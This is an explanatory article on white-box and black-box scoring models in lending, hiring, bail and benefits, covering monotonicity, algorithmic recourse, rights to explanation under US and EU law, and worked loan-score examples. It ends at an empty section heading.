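# White-box and black-box models in high-stakes decisions: interpretability, recourse and monotonicity

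## What are white-box models, black-box models, monotonicity and recourse?

Banks, employers, public agencies and courts use statistical models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, a public benefit or bail. A white-box model has a rule that a person can read and follow in full. A black-box model has a rule that is too complex for a person to follow or that its owner keeps secret. A model is monotonic if a change in a favourable direction, such as a higher income, never lowers a person's score when everything else about them stays the same. The decision subject (the person the decision is about) has recourse if they can get the decision they want from the model as it stands by changing things about themselves that they can actually change. Most of the research on these properties comes from consumer credit, but the definitions apply equally to hiring, benefits and bail.

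### From features to a decision

A model's inputs are called features, such as income, debt payments, years in the current job and number of late payments. The model combines them into a score, and the lender approves everyone whose score reaches a threshold. Developers usually create the scoring rule by training. Software finds the version of the rule that best fits the records of past borrowers, whose outcomes the lender already knows.

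Take an invented lender whose rule has three features, with money in thousands a month:

score = 10 × income − 15 × debt payments + 2 × years in the job

The lender approves scores of 20 or more. An applicant has an income of 2.8, debt payments of 1 and two years in her job, so she scores 28 − 15 + 4 = 17, and the lender refuses her because she is three points short. Dividing three by each weight gives the change in that input that would, on its own, raise her score to 20.

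| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Income rises from 2.8 to 3.1 | 31 − 15 + 4 = 20 |
| Debt payments fall from 1 to 0.8 | 28 − 12 + 4 = 20 |
| Time in the job grows from 2 to 3.5 years | 28 − 15 + 7 = 20 |

To be approved, she needs 300 more in monthly income, 200 less in monthly debt payments, or another eighteen months with the same employer. Whether refused applicants have such options depends as much on the approval threshold as on the model's weights. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) point out in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* that a model can leave refused people a way to gain approval at one threshold but none at a stricter one.

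Real credit models often turn a score of this kind into a probability of repayment or default. Logistic regression, a standard method, does this by passing the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. The curve always rises, so the ranking of applicants stays the same. Researchers often judge a model's ranking by its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. AUC covers all possible thresholds, so it does not depend on which one a lender chooses.

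### White boxes, black boxes and secrets

The loan rule is plainly a white box, since the applicant could check it with a pencil. Lenders call a rule of this type, with points for each feature, a scorecard. A short list of if-then rules is also a white box, and so is a small decision tree, which sorts people by a few yes-or-no questions. So is an additive model, which has the form

score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt payments) + f₃(years in the job)

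where each f is a curve in one feature that a person can plot and read. A scorecard with fixed weights is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

A model's type does not determine whether it is white-box, though. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) offers a strict test of whether a person could take the inputs and the model's rule and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of weights and a very deep decision tree both fail this test, and a compact neural network might do better than either. Because "reasonable" is vague, some models are borderline cases, and no definition in this field has eliminated them.

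Everyday usage is looser than Lipton's test. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) counts a method as interpretable if a person can step through the whole model, understand each part of it, or understand the procedure behind it. It includes k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases, because a person can understand the procedure. But the method's "rule" is the entire data set, which nobody can read, so it is not a white box in the strict sense. The paper also distinguishes built-in readability from explanations added after training. An added explanation only approximates the model, which remains a black box.

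Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if its function is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that US courts have used in parole and bail decisions. It takes in more than 130 factors and its formula is a trade secret, but Rudin judges from its documentation that people could interpret it if they could see it.

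So a rule can be readable without being disclosed, and a developer can publish every weight of a large neural network without anyone being able to follow the calculation. If a model is public but complicated, a decision subject at least knows which features it uses and can try out changes on it, whereas she may not be able to query a simple but secret rule at all. If the invented lender never publishes its formula, the model is a white box to the loan officer, but the applicant sees only the refusal. Rudin adds that outsiders can easily reconstruct a very simple secret rule, which gives its owner a reason to make it more complicated than it needs to be.

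### Monotonicity

For a feature where more is better, the formal condition is

f(x₁, …, xᵢ + c, …, x_d) ≥ f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, x_d)

for every increase c > 0 and every possible value of the other features. Here f is the score, xᵢ is the feature in question and d is the number of features. Where less is better, as with debt payments, c comes off instead. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) gives the condition in this one-feature form, with a credit example that runs the other way up: the predicted probability of default should not fall as the number of past-due payments grows. Many credit models score default in this way, so that a high number is bad news. In the loan example a high score is good news.

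The sign in the formula is "at least as high", and not "higher". A model that ignores income altogether is monotonic in income.

A model is fully monotonic if the condition holds for all its features, and partially monotonic if it holds only for some. *Approximation, characterization, and continuity of multivariate monotonic regression functions* (2020) gives each feature a +1 (the score may only rise with it), a −1 (the score may only fall) or a 0 (no condition). The loan rule is +1, −1, +1. The paper also notes that when the features can take any combination of values, checking one feature at a time is equivalent to checking them together. For example, if the applicant raises her income to 3.0 and cuts her debt payments to 0.9, the change can be split into two steps, one for each feature. Her score rises from 17 to 19 and then to 20.5, and since neither step can lower it, the combined change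 can't either.

Partial monotonicity is common because some features have no agreed direction. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) uses five public credit data sets and sets directions for 4 of the 20 features in one and 41 of the 64 in another. It leaves features unconstrained when the evidence is ambiguous. Categories such as owning, renting or other housing have no natural order, so there is no direction to impose.

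Monotonicity applies only with everything else fixed, which is the part of the definition that people most easily forget. Suppose the applicant gets her income of 3.1 by moving to a new employer. Her years in the job drop to zero and her score becomes 31 − 15 + 0 = 16, which is worse than before. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) uses a job change to make this point. The rule is still monotonic, because the condition does not cover cases where one feature moves in her favour and another moves against her.

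Any linear rule has a single direction for each feature, since an extra unit always adds or subtracts the same amount. But training may produce the wrong direction. Lipton observes that the learned weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. He also describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients if they had asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If training had given the loan rule a weight of −2 on years in the job, every extra year would lower an applicant's score, when someone who knows lending would have decided in advance that it should raise the score.

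Some monotonicity conditions compare two features. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, call this pairwise monotonicity. For example, an extra late payment within the last two years should count against a borrower at least as much as an extra older one. The weak version requires this only when the person starts with equal numbers of both, while the strong version requires it whatever the starting numbers. The strong version applies, for instance, when a model that predicts reoffending must always treat one more felony as at least as serious as one more misdemeanour.

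Constraints on direction limit what training can fit. To measure the loss, Koklev introduces the price of monotonicity, the percentage by which a model's performance worsens when a developer adds such constraints to the same kind of model. For AUC he defines it as

price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) ÷ AUC without constraints × 100%

If constraints lowered a model's score from 0.80 to 0.79, the relative performance loss would be 1.25%. For error measures, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed, so a positive loss always means the constraints made the model worse and a negative loss means they improved it.

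### Why readability and monotonicity are separate

Transparency and monotonicity are separate properties, and a model can have both, either one or neither. Writers on interpretability often confuse them. Rudin lists monotonicity among the constraints that can make a model interpretable, although she places models that only have to increase with one variable at the lightly constrained end of a spectrum, far from fully transparent models. Chen and Ye rightly insist that transparency does not guarantee monotonicity.

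| | Monotonic | Not monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box** | A scorecard with sensible signs, such as the loan rule | A small decision tree that approves people with two to four years in the job and refuses those with five or more |
| **Black-box (too complex)** | An ensemble of hundreds of trees, trained under constraints on every feature | A neural network trained without constraints |

The tree in the table follows an example from Barocas and colleagues. Anyone can read it in a few seconds, but an applicant who waits too long still loses her approval, and reading the rule only lets her predict the loss. Barocas and colleagues also give a subtler case, in which more debt counts against people on low incomes and in favour of people on higher ones. A tree with four branches could express that rule, and the effect of debt would then not have a single direction.

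An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, often hundreds, which is too many for a person to follow. For each feature, the training software can still ensure that the output never falls, or never rises, as the feature increases. This makes it safe to advise an applicant to keep changing a feature in the same direction. An unconstrained network might happen to be monotonic in income, but nothing in its training ensures it.

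### Recourse and its limits

Ustun and colleagues define recourse as a person's ability to obtain the outcome they want from a fixed model, so it doesn't count as recourse if the lender relaxes its policy or an official overturns the refusal. Definitions vary, and *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) collects several. It also distinguishes between two questions a refused applicant may ask, why the lender turned them down and what they can do to get the loan in future.

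Counterfactual explanations and principal reasons both address the first question. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to be different, such as "had your income been 3.1, the lender would have approved you." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes the ideal counterfactual as one that changes as little as possible. That remains the usual reading, according to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), although other types are possible. Principal reasons are the main factors behind a refusal. US credit law requires lenders to state them, as *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) notes, but they can be as bare as "length of employment", with no figure or direction.

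Neither statement amounts to recourse unless the person can act on it. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, make this precise. An action a is a list of shifts to a person's features x, which takes them to x + a. Waiting eighteen months is (0, 0, +1.5) in the loan example, and the job change was (+0.3, 0, −2). The action set A(x) contains every action that the person could really take, including doing nothing. The reachable set contains every point where those actions could leave them:

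R(x) = { x + a : a in A(x) }

Actions are limited in several ways. Some features are immutable, such as age or ever having defaulted. Others can change in only one direction, so a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Some features, like the number of credit cards, must be whole numbers. Changing one feature can also change another, as when a person adds two years of account history and grows two years older. Kothari and colleagues use "monotonicity" to mean that a person's feature can only increase, which is unrelated to whether the model's score rises or falls.

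A fixed prediction is an unfavourable prediction that no available action can change, because every point in the reachable set falls below the threshold. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, give an equivalent definition: the set of actions that lead to the wanted outcome is empty. If the applicant cannot raise her income or reduce her debt payments, and needs the money within a year, the best score she can reach is 28 − 15 + 6 = 19. Her refusal is therefore a fixed prediction, even if the lender gives her the formula.

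An auditor rarely knows that much about one person's life, so Kothari and colleagues suggest testing models against limits that apply to everyone, such as the fact that people can't get younger. This kind of test overstates what most people can do. If it finds no way for an applicant to get approved, there is none, but if it finds one, the applicant may still be unable to take it.

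## What are people owed when a model decides about them?

An applicant who is refused a loan may know the lender's whole formula and still have no way to qualify. Whether the lender has wronged her depends on what it owed her. She might have a claim to accurate records, to a good reason for the rule, or to a realistic way of qualifying. Only the last is recourse in the technical sense. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, complain that this usage invites confusion, since in ordinary English having recourse usually means being able to dispute a decision.

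### Correction, justification and recourse

The applicant to the invented lender, who scored 17 when she needed 20, could object to her refusal in any of these ways.

| Her complaint | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| "I have been in this job for four years, not two." | The lender corrects its records, and her score becomes 28 − 15 + 8 = 21 |
| "Time in the job shouldn't count." | The lender gives a good reason for using the feature, or stops using it |
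| "What can I do to get the loan?" | A change within her reach, such as paying 200 less a month on her debts |

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, call a demand for corrected records an appeal. They want people who are refused to get advice in two parts, because large data sets almost always contain errors. The first part describes the profile that would have succeeded and names someone to contact if the person already fits it. The second gives a person who doesn't fit it a date by which to make the changes. Without the first part, a lender could tell someone with a faulty record to achieve what she has already achieved.

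People need a different kind of information to judge whether a decision was justified. Some employers check credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, although Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, doubts that the scores measure it. A job applicant who learns only that her credit score counted against her can't make an informed objection, because she doesn't know what the employer thought it showed.

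A rule can also offer recourse without having any justification. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention a hiring tool, modelled on a real case, that favoured applicants named Jared. Nearly everyone could improve their score by changing their name, even though the rule was absurd.

### The case for recourse

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano start from the fact that people make long plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone needs a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a better-paid job, and the job to support a family. If a lender refuses the loan, the whole plan is at risk unless the applicant can find out what would change the decision. They cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those who lost jobs reported being unable to find another. The study is good evidence that one adverse decision can harm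 other parts of a person's life, but it doesn't show that recourse would have saved those jobs.

The argument applies to people who get the loan as well as people who don't. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls a good robust if it would still deliver its benefits in different circumstances. Friendship is an example, because a friend would help even when it was inconvenient. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think recourse is also a robust good. People can reasonably make plans if they are assured that a decision that went badly could be put right. A loan officer's one-off exception helps one applicant but gives nobody that assurance. For readers who prefer Kant to consequentialism, they add that human dignity rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life, which people can hardly exercise if nobody will tell them what the rules require.

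*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that an opaque model can undermine people's autonomy by hiding important ways of affecting its output, and that this problem can remain after developers have dealt with other worries about the model. A lender with an accurate and unbiased model could therefore still wrong its applicants.

Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation, which differs from a right to recourse. One of her examples is a scoring system that Washington, D.C. introduced to identify weak teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. In her terms, they lacked informed self-advocacy, the ability to have a say in the rules, adapt to them, and hold decision makers to account for mistakes. She thinks people have a right to explanations only if these protect a weighty interest, do so better than the alternatives,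 and don't impose too great a burden. She also limits the right to explanations from powerful institutions that people can't realistically avoid.

The kind of explanation Vredenburgh has in mind would give a loan applicant the lender's rule in general terms, the reasons for it, and information about what tends to make people repay. The applicant might still be unable to act on it, for example if the rule depended entirely on age. But one of Vredenburgh's premises is that punishment is legitimate only if people had the opportunity to avoid it by following the rules, and she applies similar reasoning to other institutions that people can't avoid. If she is right about that, people are owed both an explanation of the rule and some way of meeting it.

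Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* that decision makers have duties of consideration towards the people they judge, some about what to find out and some about how to act. They argue that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. On this view, a lender could wrong an applicant by never properly considering her case, even if she could easily reverse the refusal a month later.

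### Objections

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no general right to explanations of algorithmic decisions. In their view, each version of such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way of getting what its defenders want. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think this happens too rarely to support a right.

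Vredenburgh considers a similar objection through the case of Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected for low-skilled jobs after personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father used this to file a discrimination complaint. So Behm was able to challenge the rejections without an explanation. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh doubts that most people in Behm's position would have complained. Duties to explain may also improve decisions that nobody challenges. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosure gives organisations a reason to understand and check their own systems.

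Karlan and Kugelberg's argument is weaker when applied to recourse. An audit might show that a model leaves most people a way to qualify, but each applicant would still need to know her own.

Cost is a more practical difficulty. Detailed explanations are useless to most people, simple ones may omit what matters, and tailoring them to each person is expensive. Vredenburgh proposes describing the rules in general terms and providing free experts to help people use them. For complex algorithms, she would allow a simpler stand-in model that gives similar outputs. This is hard to reconcile with her own requirement that explanations be true, because the stand-in may be wrong about the person asking. A lender that uses a scorecard avoids this problem because it discloses the actual rule it applies.

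Sullivan and Kasirzadeh criticize recourse directly. They imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of his age. He would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more in annual income. He can change his debt and income but not his age, so a system built to provide recourse will select the explanation about debt and income, and he will never learn how much his age counted against him.

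A complex model can generate thousands of such statements about a single decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call searching through them "explanation hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers try analysis after analysis until one gives the result they want. A bank could pick statements that conceal a bias, or give incompatible ones to its customers and its regulator. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also object that advice on what to change puts the responsibility on the applicant. They compare this to a landlord who, after his building burned because it broke fire regulations, tells his tenants that the fire wouldn't have spread if they had kept furniture away from the walls and installed several fountains.

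A company that uses a readable model may still want to keep its rules secret so that competitors can't copy them. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) designed a way to explain such rules truthfully while revealing as little as possible. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below 5,000. Under their method, it could tell a 20-year-old applicant that it refuses people who have incomes below 5,000 and are 20 or younger. That is true, but she might reasonably conclude that she should apply again when she turns 21, even though her age doesn't affect the decision.

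Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should help people understand the decision, and that this is ethically preferable to offering recourse. But the 65-year-old has an interest in both, because he needs to know about his age so that he can object, and about his debt in case the objection fails. Explanation hacking is possible because the bank chooses which explanation he hears. If it published a scorecard, he could see the points for age and work out the alternatives himself. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's complaint about responsibility is harder to answer, because publishing the rule doesn't make it fair to expect him to pay off $50,000 to make up for being 65.

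Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also consider the objection that recourse creates extra work for people with the least time and money, and distracts from why one refusal can ruin them. They reply that society can tackle both problems, and that the well-off already have plenty of recourse. Rich people pay lawyers to get parking tickets cancelled, and well-connected people call in favours to find jobs. This is a good argument for sharing recourse more equally, but it doesn't establish whether written advice to refused applicants would do much to achieve that.

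### Where recourse is the wrong aim

Sometimes the change needed to reverse a decision is too much to ask of anyone. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of a would-be pilot with poor eyesight whose only options are risky surgery or giving up. Recommending the surgery implies that she alone is to blame if she declines it. They would set a limit on how demanding a system's recommended changes can be. Above that limit, the system should warn people that recourse is probably not feasible for them.

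Medical triage is a clearer case. A patient could move up the queue by becoming sicker, which no hospital should suggest, and his place also depends on how ill the other patients are. The hospital owes him sound criteria, an accurate assessment, and a reassessment if his condition changes. He may be unable to argue for these himself. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer won't pay for a treatment it has labelled "non-routine". They want relatives or appointed representatives to be able to act for people in this position, but even then the family needs the insurer to correct the label.

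In content moderation, recourse is often easy but not what the user is owed. She can usually reword a post that a platform has taken down, and advice on how to do so is useful if the post broke a reasonable rule. If it didn't, the platform should restore the post, because advice on rewording would only teach her to censor herself.

Or take a defendant whose reoffending score is high because he is 19. He can't change his age before his bail hearing. Perhaps he could lower his score a little by finding work, but a court that concentrated on this would avoid the main question of whether it is fair to detain someone partly for being young. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh add that, in the case of COMPAS, some of the responsibility probably lies with how police patrol different neighbourhoods. COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, and a defendant has no control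 over where the police go.

When a decision about public benefits is wrong, the person affected needs a way to appeal it, because changing her behaviour would not correct the error. Vredenburgh discusses an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have been earning throughout, and could receive a demand for money she didn't owe. People who know the general method can see what is wrong with it, even without the details of any individual calculation.

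### US credit law

The main US credit rules and their EU counterparts do not require lenders to leave applicants a way to qualify, or to tell them about one if it exists. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons, in practice no more than four. But under the official interpretation quoted by Barocas and colleagues, lenders "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant".

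The official interpretation also suggests two methods for choosing the reasons, and neither involves finding the easiest change. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, and the other compares them with the average for those who only just passed. Suppose people who only just pass at the invented lender average an income of 2.6, debt payments of 1 and five years in the job, which gives 26 − 15 + 10 = 21. The refused applicant has two more points than they do for income, the same for debt, and six fewer for time in the job, so her notice would give "length of employment" as the reason. She might then decide to wait eighteen months, although she could also qualify by reducing her monthly debt payments by 200.

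The legislative history shows that Congress also hoped the notices would teach people where their credit falls short. *Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, likewise presents them as a tool for improving one's credit or correcting mistakes. Recourse is thus among the purposes of the law, but the lender only has to give accurate reasons, even if the applicant can do nothing about them. The circular stresses that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, which would make it hard to defend adding an age condition that the lender's rule doesn't contain.

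The CFPB's guidance on complex models has been unstable. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. The bureau's director at the time said that this did not diminish an applicant's right to a specific explanation. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. It is less clear whether the 2023 circular still stands. Mogilnicki and Stein's *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* (2023) argued from the start that it conflicted with the law. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, an article in the trade publication National Mortgage Professional, reports a new "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026, but its message is so similar to the withdrawn circular's that the number may be a mistake for 2022-03. Lenders must give reasons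 with or without a circular, because the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended Regulation B and took effect on 21 July 2026. Its main changes concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, not the duty to give reasons. The rule may still make refusals harder to contest. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, it states that the Act doesn't cover disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group. An applicant whose notice pointed to such a practice would then have one fewer legal argument. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which three other organisations joined, challenges the rule in federal court.

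### EU law

Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* describes the relevant parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act as safeguards for fair decisions and fair procedures. These safeguards help people hold a decision maker to account, but they don't guarantee anything about the outcome of a person's next application.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision is allowed because it is necessary for a contract or the person consented, they can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A lender may still refuse them after reviewing the case. In a 2023 case about the German credit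 agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so Article 22 can apply to a credit agency even when another company issues the refusal.

Lawyers long disagreed about how much a company has to reveal. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* argued that a company need not disclose the whole algorithm, and that describing its logic, perhaps with a list of data sources or variables, would be enough. In February 2025 the Court of Justice set a more demanding standard in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data, and that a complex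 formula alone would not suffice. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

The judgment comes closest to recourse where the Court suggests that a company might explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. But the Court did not require that the customer be able to make the change, so "you would have passed if you were ten years older" could qualify. It also tied the explanation to the customer's right to contest the decision, not to their chances of a better result next time.

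Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to an explanation to decisions in which a human takes part. It covers most systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. When an organisation uses such a system's output to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation doesn't have to say what the person could do differently.

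The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86 and most of the rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for uses such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, a postponement would make it unclear whether applicants can use it yet. The GDPR is therefore the safer basis for a request in late 2026.

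## Why does monotonicity make advice to an applicant dependable?

A lender's explanation covers how the model treats the applicant as she is and, at best, one version of her who would have got the loan. By the time she applies again, she will probably match neither. She may have saved more or less than the lender suggested, and she will be older. If the model is monotonic, the lender will also approve anyone who is at least as good in every feature as the version who would have got the loan, so she doesn't have to follow the advice exactly for it to work.

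### From one approved profile to many

Suppose a lender's model is monotonic in all its features and the lender approves a profile a. Take a second profile b that is at least as good in every feature. It is possible to get from a to b by improving one feature at a time, and no step can lower the score, so the lender must approve b too. If every feature is written so that more is better, and t is the approval threshold, the argument is

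if a ≤ b and f(a) ≥ t, then f(b) ≥ t

The invented lender approves someone with an income of 3.1, debt payments of 1 and two years in the job, so it must also approve someone with an income of 3.4, debt payments of 0.9 and three years in the job. We can know this without calculating the second applicant's score.

An applicant can therefore safely go further than the lender advised. If she gets only halfway, her score may still be too low, but it can't be lower than when she started.

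Monotonicity matters because, as Barocas and colleagues point out, decision subjects often can't jump straight to a recommended value. They have to move towards it in increments, may never reach it, and may lack the control to avoid going past it. For example, an employee who asks for a raise gets whatever her employer offers. Without monotonicity, she could end up worse off if she falls short of the target or exceeds it.

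The guarantee applies only if nothing gets worse in the meantime. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) gives the example of an applicant who reaches the savings target she was set, but the lender refuses her again because her weekly working hours have fallen slightly. This could happen with a monotonic model too, but she could protect herself by saving more than the target, since extra savings can't count against her. Under the loan rule, an applicant who raises her income to 3.2 when she needs only 3.1 has a point to spare, so she would still qualify if her monthly debt payments rose by 66.

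### When the score rises and then falls

Suppose the lender replaces "2 × years in the job" with a curve learned from its records. The curve rises by 2 points a year up to year four and then falls by 3 points a year, perhaps because a few long-serving borrowers happened to default. The applicant's income and debt payments stay at 2.8 and 1.

| Years in the job | Score with the fixed weight | Score with the curve |
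|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 17 |
| 3.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 21 | 21 |
| 4.5 | 22 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 23 | 18 |
| 6 | 25 | 15 |

Under either rule, the lender would refuse her today and could truthfully tell her that she would qualify with eighteen more months in her job. With the fixed weight, that advice stays true however long she waits. With the curve, her score drops below 20 again once she has been in the job for four years and four months, so the advice holds for only ten months, and the lender would refuse her if she applied at five years.

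The curve can also hurt applicants whose advice from the lender had nothing to do with their time in the job. Consider an applicant with an income of 2.6, debt payments of 1 and four years in the job. She scores 19 under either rule, and the lender tells her she needs 100 more a month. She gets the raise a year later. With the fixed weight she now scores 27 − 15 + 10 = 22, but with the curve she scores 27 − 15 + 5 = 17, lower than before the raise.

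A bare principal reason such as "length of employment" would help an applicant even less. If the model is monotonic in that feature and she knows which direction is favourable, she can at least work out from the phrase which way the feature needs to change. Under the curve, an applicant refused at five years would naturally assume that she hadn't been in her job long enough, but if she waited another year, her score would fall from 18 to 15.

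### What applicants take for granted

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her and tells her to increase her balance to $14,000. She works out that if she earned $55,000, she could save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that neither a higher income nor a balance above $14,000 would hurt her application, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. The paper shows a random forest for which assumptions like these fail, because moving a feature beyond its recommended value brings back the refusal.

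If the bank's model were monotonic in income and balance, her first assumption would be correct. The second would still be uncertain, because age has no obvious favourable direction and a developer might leave it unconstrained. Partial monotonicity therefore protects an applicant only when the constrained features change.

Günther and colleagues also prove that a counterfactual can be uninformative about the model even if the applicant could go further in a favourable direction from that one point and still be approved. It becomes informative if the decision holds throughout some region around the point, or if the same change works for everyone in a region around the applicant. A region of approval is easy to find in a fully monotonic model, because an applicant who goes slightly past the recommended profile in every feature can fall back a little in all of them and still qualify.

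For other models, Günther and colleagues suggest that the lender work out the region and describe it on an "explanation card". Their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. According to the card, this will work as long as her savings stay above 100 DM and she doesn't open a checking account, but a change in her job or number of dependants may alter the decision. Stating these conditions makes the advice much more useful, but the lender has to establish them for each applicant, who then has to keep to them.

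Advice can also change from one application to the next. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhou, 2023) studies people who follow part of a lender's advice, apply again, and get new advice if refused. Someone might be able to pay off only two of four credit cards, or might hope that $800 more a month will be enough when the lender recommended $1,000.

In one of Zhou's examples, a mortgage model approves people with $10,000 in savings and $1,000 of debt, and also people with $40,000 in savings and $4,000 of debt. An applicant has $20,000 in savings and $2,000 of debt. A common search method, which makes small adjustments to her profile for as long as they help, directs her to the profile with $40,000 in savings. She gets halfway, to $30,000 in savings and $3,000 of debt, and applies again. The method now directs her to the profile with $10,000 in savings, and when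 she gets halfway there, she is back to $20,000 in savings and $2,000 of debt.

This loop is possible only because the lender sometimes advises her to save less or owe more. If the model were monotonic in both features, she would never need to do either. The lender approves applicants with $10,000 in savings and $1,000 of debt, so it would have to approve her once she cut her debt to $1,000, however far her savings exceeded $10,000. When all advice points in favourable directions, new advice can't undo earlier progress. It can still waste effort, for instance if the lender tells her to switch from paying off debt to raising her income before she has paid off enough debt to be approved.

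Zhou's experiments suggest that such problems are real but vary by setting. He trained random forests on two public data sets, one on income and one on credit, and simulated people who completed a fixed share of each recommendation. Most of those who completed at least 30% each time eventually got the result they wanted. Partial progress raised the total effort required by as much as 80% in some settings, but lowered it in others because the recommended changes were larger than necessary and people could stop early.

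### Testing for recourse with one query

Monotonicity also makes it easy to find out whether an applicant has any recourse. Suppose that she can change each feature independently of the others, within limits. Let b be the profile in which every feature has the best value she can reach. She can reach b itself, because the changes don't interfere with one another, and no other profile within her reach is better than b in any feature. No reachable profile can therefore have a higher score than b. The lender needs only one query, meaning one run of the model on one profile:

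recourse exists if and only if f(b) ≥ t

Suppose that within a year the original applicant could raise her income to 2.9, cut her debt payments to 0.9 and reach three years in the job. Her best score would be 29 − 13.5 + 6 = 21.5, so she has recourse. If only her time in the job could change, the query would return 19, which would confirm that she has no recourse.

The test doesn't work with the curve that rises and then falls. If the applicant can wait up to three years but can change nothing else, a lender that assumed more years were always better would check her score at five years. The lender would find that it was 18 and conclude that she had no recourse, although she would qualify after eighteen months.

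For models in general, Kothari and colleagues have to check every profile in the reachable set to certify that a prediction is fixed. With ten features and five reachable values for each, that is 5¹⁰, or almost 9.8 million, profiles. They save time by listing the possible changes separately for groups of features that don't affect one another, and by reusing the lists for different models. But if a list is incomplete and contains no approved profile, their method can't determine whether the prediction is fixed, and it can't certify fixed predictions when features are continuous. The single query has neither problem, because it doesn't need a list.

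A partially monotonic model may require more queries. If it has no constraint on housing, for example, the lender must test the applicant's best profile, b, once for each type of housing open to her. If features are linked, as when a new job raises her income but resets her years in the job to zero, she may be unable to reach b. Approval at b would then not prove that she has recourse, though refusal would still prove that she has none.

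### Finding which features have to change

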